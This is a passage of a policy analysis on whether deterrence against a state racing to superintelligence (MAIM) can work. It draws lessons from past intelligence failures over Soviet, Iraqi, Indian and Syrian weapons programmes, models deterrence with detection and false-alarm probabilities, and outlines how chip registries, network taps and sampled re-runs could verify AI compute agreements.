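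The analysts had better evidence than their estimate of Soviet ore reserves. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted their ore estimate instead and concluded that the country could not sustain a programme that large.

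An American weather plane detected the test on 3 September, when its filters collected radioactive particles on a flight from Japan to Alaska (Burr 2009). This was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The false alarms did little harm because each alert led only to more sampling and laboratory work. Several laboratories confirmed the finding within three weeks, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

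The news contributed to NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a huge increase in military spending. The CIA closed the office that had produced the estimates. Yet the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, shocked Washington again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that Moscow at first opposed a treaty banning such weapons, then changed its position in 1971. It signed the treaty in 1972. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to start a large new programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more effective as weapons.

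Western governments had largely stopped looking for biological weapons programmes. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired their experts. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The US government suspected a treaty violation and complained repeatedly, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. That same year, a senior British official still called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous".

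Most of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Its institutes were large, but equipment for growing bacteria can be used to make vaccines as well as weapons. The truth came out when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and, as the National Security Archive recounts, described an enormous system. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992.

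Even insiders knew only part of what the Soviet biological weapons programme was doing. About 30 of the 4,200 employees at the Vector institute had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat's managers were not told about decisions at the top, and that the official documents are still secret. Historians therefore know a good deal about what the institutes made but much less about how the leadership meant to use it. American agencies may have known more than the public record suggests, since many of their reports are also still classified.

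In the late 1960s the United States also ran a covert campaign to mislead the Soviet Union, falsely implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that, in historians' view, the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped working on biological weapons.

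### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq ran its secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to these facilities. The inspectors had little authority to look beyond the declared sites. The negotiators who designed the system had apparently assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret sites and report them.

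Intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites before the 1991 Gulf War. According to the US Air Force's survey of the war, American planners began it with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Some were large industrial plants. Iraq was enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and analysts were not looking for it. Only Iraq's defeat revealed how close it had come to building a bomb. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate undeclared sites.

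Biological weapons inspectors had more success once they gained access. They learned that Iraq had ordered tons of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, from a British company. According to *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, Iraqi hospitals used only 200 kilograms a year. Like the Bitterfeld calcium, the purchase was far too large for civilian use to explain.

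Eleven years later, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The evidence included a shipment of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges, and a defector's account of mobile biological laboratories. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and the defector had made up his story. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

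Analysts underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and this contributed to their overestimate before the 2003 invasion. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts who remembered the first mistake were determined not to repeat it, and treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Inspectors in Iraq did better. Shortly before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the US government did not accept this as sufficient. Access can therefore correct a false alarm only if the government that raised it is willing to believe the inspectors.

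### Counting missiles and watching a test site

In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. After it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought it might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. They based those figures largely on what Soviet factories could produce, and Soviet leaders encouraged them by boasting. American spy planes had found no deployed missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country. By September 1961 satellites had covered much more of it, and the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. By then the United States had decided to expand its own missile force.

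India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised the United States even though it knew where the test site was. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations there, and American diplomats had used the evidence to persuade India to call off a test. The episode taught Indian engineers what the satellites could see, so in 1998 they worked at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning. An official inquiry under Admiral David Jeremiah placed much of the blame on analysts' assumption that India's new governing party did not mean its promise to make the country a nuclear power.

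India's success in hiding the work shows a drawback of acting on intelligence. A government that sabotages a data centre, or confronts its rival with photographs of one, may reveal how it found the site and make the next one harder to find.

### The Syrian reactor

Israel detected Syria's secret reactor in time to destroy it. The building stood in the desert near the Euphrates, and Syria had added walls and a roof to hide its resemblance to a North Korean reactor. Satellite images showed a large building but not what it was. Photographs taken inside, which Israel reportedly obtained around March 2007, showed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September, shortly before it could have started operating, and Syria did not retaliate.

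Israel's destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria is the case closest to what MAIM proposes. American analysts were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush therefore declined to attack. Israel, which had more to lose by wrongly holding back, attacked without waiting for the missing evidence. Several years later, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

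### Which kinds of evidence held up

The table compares what observers got right in each case before the truth came out.

| Case | Sites and equipment | Purpose or intent | Progress or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Good evidence of uranium production, but discounted | Right | Up to four years too late |
| Soviet biological weapons | Scale missed | Suspected but unproven until 1989 | Missed |
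| Iraq before 1991 | Most sites missed | Suspected | Underestimated |
| India, 1998 | Test site known, preparations missed | Wrong | Ability to test known, date missed |
| Missile gap | Far too high before satellites, much closer afterwards | Expected a rapid build-up | Overestimated |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Tubes real, stockpiles imaginary | Wrong | Overestimated |
| Syria, 2007 | Right | Reactor identified, weapons programme uncertain | Right |

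The cases only partly support the common claim that large fixed installations are easier to find than laboratories whose work could be civilian or military. Satellites corrected the count of Soviet missile launchers and helped identify the Syrian reactor. But some of Iraq's plants and many of Biopreparat's institutes were also large, and their size made them visible without showing what they were for. Analysts recognised the Syrian building because they knew what a reactor of that type looked like and had pictures of the inside.

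Counts of equipment were generally more reliable than judgements of intent or progress when analysts had actually counted. The calcium shipments and the launchers in satellite photographs were good guides. Analysts inferred the uranium reserves from geology and the early missile figures from factory capacity rather than counting, and both estimates were badly wrong. In 2002 analysts were right that the tubes existed but wrong about their use.

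In AI, Epoch's figures for a data centre it has photographed resemble the launcher counts, while an estimate of what China can achieve with the chips it is thought to have is more like the uranium estimate. In 1949 analysts were confident that scarce materials and export controls would hold the Soviet Union back, but they underestimated what it could do with inferior supplies. Chips are easier to account for than undiscovered ore, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that a developer with less hardware can come close to the leaders. A chip shortage may therefore be good evidence that a rival cannot build a huge cluster and much weaker evidence that it is years behind.

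### Data on detection rates

Seven cases cannot establish a detection rate. Baker's review of nuclear verification comes closer to doing so, though it mostly concerns inspectors rather than spies. It lists seven countries that sought nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ordinary safeguards system missed secret work in six of them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. In the seventh, North Korea, the first inspections revealed that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared.

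The record at declared sites is much better. No country is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. These safeguards aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. No country acquired a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea withdrew before acquiring one, and other members that sought weapons abandoned their programmes or were discovered before they finished.

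Since the late 1990s many countries have accepted the wider inspections that followed the failure in Iraq. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but hardly any country has tested it. The system is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under the system had undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites.

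Tests are the easiest nuclear activity to detect. An international network of about 300 sensor stations picked up all six of North Korea's known explosions.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use a simulation to ask whether better technology could make secret nuclear programmes harder to detect. They define a relative advantage index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

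P is a state's ability to hide a programme at time t, and D is the ability of others to detect it. The simulation starts with detection well ahead, with D at 50 and P at 20. P then grows smoothly, driven partly by commercial AI, while D rises in occasional steps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis. As P overtakes D, hidden programmes become more likely to succeed, and a large enough lead for P encourages more states to try. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

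| How fast the ability to hide doubles at first | Two modest improvements in detection | Three large improvements, starting in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 76% | 59% |

In Allison and Herzog's simulation, early investment in detection helps a great deal when technology advances at an ordinary pace and much less when it advances very quickly. They present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and its percentages deserve little weight. An 11-point change in the index, from detectors slightly ahead to slightly behind, cuts the chance of detection from about 91% to 19%. They chose that steepness to match the IAEA's 90% target, but that target applies to material at declared sites, and the simulation is about secret ones. They also check their assumed rate of attempts against four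 programmes uncovered since 1991, a count that leaves out any that stayed hidden.

### How far AI differs

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties. He thinks the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame, if governments develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and start with a limited system they can later expand. But he considers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and he assumes inspectors have access, so the comparison is less encouraging for a state watching a rival without its consent.

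Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to detect because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. In 1949, the United States detected fallout from the first Soviet test and learned within weeks that its estimate of Soviet progress was wrong. An intelligence recursion would produce no equivalent event, so a government could go on believing a wrong estimate until its rival used the resulting AI. Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes because it leaves little physical trace.

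Nuclear monitoring concentrates on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium because engineers can assemble a weapon from them in a small laboratory. Chips might be the equivalent thing to monitor for AI, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, whereas physics sets a minimum for the material in a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its standard, and although critics think a bomb might need only 1 to 4 kilograms, the true figure does not fall every year.

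Biological weapons are probably the better comparison for work inside an AI laboratory. Biopreparat's equipment had civilian uses, few of its staff knew the whole purpose, and outsiders learned the truth from a defector. But its civilian work was mostly a cover, while an AI company has real customers who may provide most of its income, so proving that it also had a dangerous project would require more than exposing a cover story.

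Private ownership helps observers in other ways. Governments ran all the programmes in these cases, and Pasechnik had to flee his country to describe his work. American AI companies leave a long public record, and their employees can resign and speak publicly. A foreign government can learn more about them from open sources than the CIA could learn about Soviet physics in 1948. Much of that openness could disappear if a government took control of the work.

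The most important difference between these weapons programmes and frontier AI development may be speed. The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was wrong by up to four years, and the Soviet biological programme ran for about seventeen years before Pasechnik described it. Even in Syria, Israel took about six months to act after it obtained the decisive photographs. It had that long because the reactor was unfinished, but in some forecasts an entire AI recursion takes less than six months.

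## How good observation must be for deterrence to work

Deterrence requires a state that is tempted to race to expect a worse result from racing than from holding back. It does not require rivals to see everything that state does in AI. No government could count on seeing that much, since agencies have missed or misjudged several weapons programmes even with years to look. Better observation and heavier punishment both make racing less attractive, but mistaken attacks reduce the benefit of holding back, because a state may be attacked even if it does not race.

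### The choice facing a state that could race

Suppose one state is deciding whether to race to superintelligence while another, the observer, watches it. Five quantities affect the decision:

- G is what the state gains if its race succeeds.
- c is what the race costs.
- L is the extra loss from an attack, beyond the loss of the project itself.
- d is the chance that the observer finds a real project and stops it in time.
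- f is the chance that the observer attacks by mistake although the state has held back.

A state that races can expect (1 − d)G − dL − c. A state that holds back can expect −fL, because the observer may attack it anyway. Holding back is the better choice when

(d − f)L > (1 − d)G − c

The left side is the additional loss the state should expect from attacks if it races. The right side is the gain it should expect from racing if it would lose only the project in an attack.

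Let G be 100 and c be 5. The table shows how high d must be before the state does better by holding back.

| Extra loss from an attack (L) | No mistaken attacks | f = 10% | f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 63% | 67% | 77% |
| 100 | 48% | 53% | 68% |
| 300 | 24% | 31% | 54% |

If a state loses only its project in an attack, the observer has to stop 95% of real projects for deterrence to work. A state that tries and fails ends up just 5 units worse off than one that never tried, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. Rehman and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They wrote that halting its own AI development leaves a state essentially as badly off as suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses its programme either way.

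With L at 100, the observer can miss nearly half of all projects and still deter, if it seldom attacks by mistake. If f rises from 10% to 40%, the required d rises from about 53% to about 68%, because holding back protects the state less. If f is as high as d, even the most severe punishment cannot deter, because the state is just as likely to be attacked whether it races or not.

The agency in the earlier example, which reviewed its evidence every three months, had about a 90% chance (d) of detecting a six-month recursion in time, and a 19% chance (f) of raising a false alarm over the same period about a state that had held back. If the observer attacked on every alarm and its attacks always worked, a threat with L at 100 would easily deter, because d would have to exceed only 57%, but a threat to the project alone would not deter. If the recursion took nine weeks, d would fall to 25% and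 f to about 7%, and L would have to be about four times G to deter.

An observer can therefore make up for poor intelligence with heavier punishment, though at a greater risk of escalation.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, d is the chance that the observer both finds a project and stops it. If attacks worked only 70% of the time, d could never exceed 70%, and threatening only the project would not deter, however good the intelligence was. At that success rate, with L at 100 and f at 10%, the observer would have to find 75% of projects, assuming that a failed attack did no other damage.

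A state that holds back may also fear that the observer will build superintelligence first. Suppose the chance of this is 50%, the state would lose 100 units if it happened, and the state could prevent it only by winning the race. The required d then rises from 53% to 62%.

Leaders may not weigh gains and losses according to the formula. MIRI notes that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter a government even when the average result favours racing. Fear or ambition could have the opposite effect. MIRI also doubts that either the United States or China would accept possible inferiority, and this reluctance would make the gain from racing look larger to both.

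Finally, the state acts on its own estimate of d. If it overrates its secrecy, it may race even though the observer would catch it. The observer could correct the mistake by revealing what it can see, but India's engineers learned from such a disclosure how to hide their next nuclear test.

### When a state can arm in secret

The formula also treats d and f as fixed, although an observer chooses how much evidence to demand before it attacks. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this choice. It assumes that a state causes a rapid shift in power by deciding to invest in its military, and that its adversary can go to war to prevent the shift. Earlier theories of preventive war attributed such shifts to economic growth.

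In one model, peace prevails if an adversary can see a state's military investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the investment can escape detection, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

A race to superintelligence is also an investment that a government can choose to make or permit, so the model fits MAIM well. The model supports MAIM's logic when each side can see what the other is doing, but it also supports the fear that poor observation will lead to mistaken attacks.

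Let L be 100 again, and suppose that the observer finds 40% of real projects and never sees evidence of one that does not exist. That is below the required 48%, so if the observer attacked only on evidence, the other state would race. But if the other state always raced, the observer would do better to attack even without evidence. Neither pattern is stable, so each side has to act unpredictably.

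If the observer's attacks always work and it considers missing a project nine times as bad as attacking a state that has none, the other state races about 16% of the time. When the observer finds nothing, it attacks 75% of the time, and 90% of those attacks hit a state with no project. If it found 45% of projects, it would attack without evidence half the time, and above 48% it would not need to. Real governments would be much more reluctant to start a war, but the example shows that a small improvement in observation can make a large difference near the point where deterrence begins to work.

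In a different model, uncertainty can also prevent wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. In most models of this problem, states know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, they must estimate it from past and present capabilities, and the problem still causes wars, but fewer than in the existing models.

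The two results are compatible. A government has less reason to attack if it doubts that an AI lead will ever become decisive, and more reason if it is certain that one will but cannot tell whether its rival is racing. The second situation is more likely under MAIM's monopoly premise.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a related problem in cyberwarfare. Its model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack. The defender receives an uncertain signal about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

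The defender can raise a false alarm, fail to detect an attack or blame the wrong attacker. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged its centrifuges for more than a year. Iranian engineers suspected faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

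In the model, a state attacks if its gain exceeds the expected loss from the *increase* in the chance of retaliation that its attack would cause. This expected loss has the same form as (d − f)L, since a state that might suffer retaliation anyway has less to lose by attacking. Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in their model. Each remaining warning is more credible, so the defender acts on it more often, and an attack raises the chance of a warning by a larger amount.

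Some improvements in a defender's intelligence about attacks can weaken deterrence, even when there is only one potential attacker. In one example, the attacker would gain a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation. The defender receives a warning after 75% of attacks and in 25% of cases without one. It is willing to retaliate only if it thinks an attack is at least as likely as not. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of warnings.

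Now suppose the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that proves the attacker's guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. A warning without the snippet becomes weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained it. The defender retaliates after only a third of such warnings, and the attacker now attacks a third of the time. Similarly, if an observer recruited a source in a laboratory and the source reported nothing, the observer might become less willing to act on satellite images that would once have been enough.

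The defender can do better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker then attacks less often or equally often. But the best policy does not increase retaliation after every warning, and may reduce it when the evidence is particularly ambiguous.

The model's results on weapons raise a difficulty for MAIM's escalation ladder. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken it. A defender that is unsure who is guilty may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have responded more severely, and potential attackers know this. The option of covert sabotage could likewise weaken deterrence against a rival that would otherwise have feared a missile strike. However, the model covers a single exchange, so it leaves out the ladder's main advantage, which is that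 a state can respond mildly at first and escalate if its rival carries on.

Blaming the wrong party is probably a smaller problem for a state watching data centres than for a victim of cyberattacks, because a data centre has a fixed location. Attribution matters more once sabotage begins, since a developer that cannot tell who disrupted its training run will find it hard to retaliate. That makes the threat of covert sabotage easier to carry out.

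### Whether observation is a strict precondition

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM could work, but only after states repair its system of observation. He would start with clear thresholds for action and a wider set of indicators, including talent and energy. He accepts that no deterrence framework is perfect, so he is not asking for complete knowledge. The formula supports his view that combining a low d with a high f is dangerous. It does not support a fixed standard that observation must meet before deterrence can begin, because the required d depends on what else the would-be racer stands to gain or lose.

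Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because threats tied to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would encourage it to choose safer ones. Suppose a slower, safer project would bring the state 40 units and the observer would leave it alone. Racing is then worthwhile only if it brings more than 40 units, rather than more than 0, so even with L at 0, the required d falls from 95% to 55%. MIRI likewise sees promise in combining threats with inducements, such as credible assurances that states will share the benefits of AI. But to leave safer projects alone, the observer would have to distinguish them from dangerous ones, which is harder than finding a large data centre.

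Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If the cost of racing rose from 5 to 30, a threat to the project alone would need a d of 70% to deter the racer. But the protection would also make the project harder to find and destroy, so d could fall by more than the required level does.

Deterrence can work with incomplete information and an imprecise red line. But the model by Baliga and colleagues suggests that ambiguity about the response weakens deterrence, because a state that decides only after seeing the evidence will retaliate too rarely to deter as well as it could. A government might get some of the benefits of both ambiguity and commitment by leaving the exact line vague while making it clear that it would act.

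Wildeford and Delaney argue that better observation would not be enough to make MAIM work, because a government that knew exactly what its rival was doing might still not attack. Firing missiles at a data centre would be an abnormal response to training a frontier model, which is normal behaviour today. Threats of retaliation might also deter the government from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which warned of a possible nuclear response to cyberattacks.

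Suppose that the observer detects 80% of projects in time, has a 50% chance of attacking each one it detects, and succeeds in 70% of its attacks. It would stop 28% of projects, and perfect detection would raise this only to 35%. With L at 100, d would have to exceed 50% even if f were only 5%.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM. It could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects, and make its progress hard for a rival to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination on red lines and escalation. If China did the same, both states would have much less to fear from racing. How much observation deterrence needs therefore depends on the threat, and observation alone is never enough.

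### Moving the line back

MIRI's proposal to draw the red line at chips and data centres should raise the chance of detecting a violation (d) and lower the chance of a false alarm (f), because an observer would have more time to check what it saw. Waiting for stronger evidence of a recursion would lower both chances.

The drawback of this remedy is that a state obeying an early line gives up many ordinary benefits of advanced AI as well as superintelligence. If those ordinary benefits are worth 20 units, the gain from crossing the line rises from 100 to 120. With L at 100 and f at 10%, the required d rises from 53% to 57%. That increase matters little if observers can find nearly all large data centres. The line would also have to move as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell.

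Persuading either government to accept the line is a greater difficulty. The deterring state would have to threaten an attack over something both countries do every year and their economies increasingly depend on, and it would probably have to obey the same limit. MIRI's remedy therefore makes detection much easier but the threat harder to believe, until governments see a large concentration of chips as dangerous.

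### The circularity objection

MIRI argues that a state cannot use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections if it needs those inspections to see what it is threatening to punish. If the state threatened unrelated assets instead, MIRI adds, anything its rival disclosed under that pressure would need the closest scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

The best reply is to base the threat on something the observer can already see. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. The same commenter concedes that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The threat could also be based on the sign of hostile intent that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, which is hardening combined with a refusal of transparency. A state would know if a rival had refused its inspectors, so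 d would be close to 100% for that refusal.

This reply answers the logical objection, but a practical one remains. Laboratories have ordinary reasons for secrecy, so a state that treated secrecy as proof of a bid for dominance would have to condemn its own laboratories too. A refusal to allow access would be more informative if the two sides had already agreed on a form of access that protected ordinary secrets, but reaching that agreement would itself solve much of the problem.

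A state could also break the circle in stages. Suppose it can already stop 60% of large projects and has a 10% chance of attacking by mistake. With L at 100, that is enough to deter. It could then offer not to attack any site that its inspectors had cleared. If this reduced the chance of a mistaken attack from 10% to 2%, the other state's expected loss would fall from 10 units to 2, so that state would have a reason to accept inspections that harmed it by less than 8 units. This is one way deterrence could create the demand for transparency that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

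The exchange depends on what share of projects the observer can already stop. If it could stop only 40%, the other state would do better to race and would have little interest in an offer that protected it only if it held back. MIRI's objection is therefore strongest for projects that are hard to see from outside, such as a recursion on existing chips, and weakest for new data centres large enough for satellites to find.

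## How agreed verification would work

An offer to spare any site that inspectors have cleared is useful only if the inspectors can tell what happens there. Most designs for such inspections have not been put into practice, although engineers have begun testing some components.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to account for new chips as factories make them, find existing chips that a state has not declared, and confirm that declared chips are used only as their owner says. An agreement needs all three, because a perfect record of one data centre is of little use if a second one is undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more emphasis on checking declared chips than on the other two tasks.

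### Accounting for new chips

A chip registry would track every AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to the data centre where a developer installs it. Because few companies make these chips and their memory, inspectors could check one company's figures against another's. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, and manufacturers deliver 6.6 million stacks in a year when the registry gains a million chips. The inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 600,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. Ordinary wastage might explain some of the missing stacks.

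Koopmanschap and Barten would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They expect a registry to keep working even if the compute threshold falls, since it follows individual chips. But they do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. Huawei's chips, for example, would enter the registry reliably only if China let inspectors into the factories that make them.

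After a developer has installed a chip, inspectors need to know that it stays where it is. They could count the chips in person and set up security cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing immediately. Alternatively, each chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer could make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The method could therefore detect a chip's move to another continent, but not to the next building.

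In a remote location check, the chip would sign each answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think these checks probably require better protection against tampering than chips have now.

### Finding undeclared chips

States would declare most existing chips when they joined the system. Inspectors would have to search for the rest using sales records, tips and satellites, which become unreliable at small sites. If the registry recorded every new chip, inspectors would need to search thoroughly only once, because the hidden stock could not grow.

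According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI development by agreement. There were 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks if they were all at one site. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

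Inspectors who suspected a particular building could use a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site they choose, whether or not the state has declared it. The nuclear inspectors who missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 had little authority to make such visits. Inspectors would still need a reason to pick one building among thousands, which an employee might provide.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. It also proposes a whistleblower programme through which employees could privately report a narrow class of violations. Neither measure needs new technology, but both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others.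 Inspectors would then have an 87% chance of receiving a report within the year if 200 people knew, but only an 18% chance if 20 did.

### One training run from registration to report

To illustrate the checks on declared chips, suppose an agreement allows training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP if developers declare them. An American developer declares a run on 10,000 H100s for 20 days, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Chinese inspectors check the run, and American inspectors do the same in China. The example combines parts of several proposals, and nobody has yet reported carrying out the whole sequence.

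The developer does not want to hand over its code, data or model, so it gives the inspectors hashes of them instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. The hash therefore commits the developer to a file without revealing it, and a computer can later hash the file again to check whether the developer has altered it.

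| Stage | Who records what | What inspectors check | What a cheat would have to falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the factory | The manufacturer registers each serial number | Chip output against deliveries of memory and packaging | Records at several companies |
| Chips arrive | The developer declares the building and the number of chips | A physical count, seals and camera footage | The count, or the seals and footage |
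| The developer plans the run | It commits to its code and data and states the planned compute | Whether the plan respects the limit | The plan |
| Training | Devices on the cables record hashes of the traffic, and meters record power | Whether the records arrive without gaps | Traffic and power records that agree with each other |
| Sampling | The developer supplies records for the segments inspectors choose | Whether re-running each segment gives the declared result | A computation that reproduces the result |
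| Closing the accounts | The developer lists what every chip did | Whether declared work explains all 4.8 million chip-hours | How much computing the declared work needed |
| Final report | The developer commits to the finished model | Agreed tests on that exact model | Which model takes the tests, or how it behaves in them |

The later checks make it harder to cheat in the earlier ones. If the developer trained a larger model than it declared, it would use chip-hours that its accounts did not explain. It could invent harmless work to fill the gap, but the inspectors might then pick that work to re-run.

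### Recording traffic without trusting the recorder

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for MIRI, describes in detail how to make these records. It would put a network tap, which copies the traffic passing through a cable, on every cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. The taps hash the traffic continuously without interpreting it and send the inspectors only the hashes. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing what each batch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

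The developer may suspect that the inspectors' tap is a spying device, while the inspectors may suspect that the developer has tampered with the tap. Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on a digital chip that both would trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

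His design relies instead on optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that divide a beam of light into identical copies. A splitter has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. One splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends out. The developer can hash its own record of the traffic and confirm that the tap is sending the right hashes and nothing else. The developer's equipment also re-sends the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the hashes have not changed on the way.

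Inspectors also need to know if someone has deleted a record. Cankaya suggests that the tap could regularly sign a summary calculated from all its hashes so far. If a hash went missing between the tap and the inspectors, the next summary would not match the hashes they had received.

The design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers while exchanging mostly text with the outside, which a tap can handle. Training chips exchange far more data, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample very fast links inside it. Links between distant training sites would be harder still to secure. A reply to a reader below the online draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, calls training across several data centres "a tricky edge case" and says future clusters will probably be large enough to make it unnecessary.

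### Re-running random samples

Matching hashes show that the developer has not changed its records, but the records could have been false from the start. Inspectors therefore have to repeat some of the work. In Cankaya's plan, they choose hashes at random, and the developer feeds the corresponding records into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. The developer's side, the inspectors' side and a third party each provide at least one of these computers. All of them repeat the computation, and a verdict is released only if their results match.

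An inspecting state may not have powerful AI chips that it trusts. It could use ordinary ones controlled by a much simpler computer that it does trust. The simple computer would send the AI chips the inputs but not the result the developer claimed, and would then compare their output with that result. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match because it would not have the claimed result.

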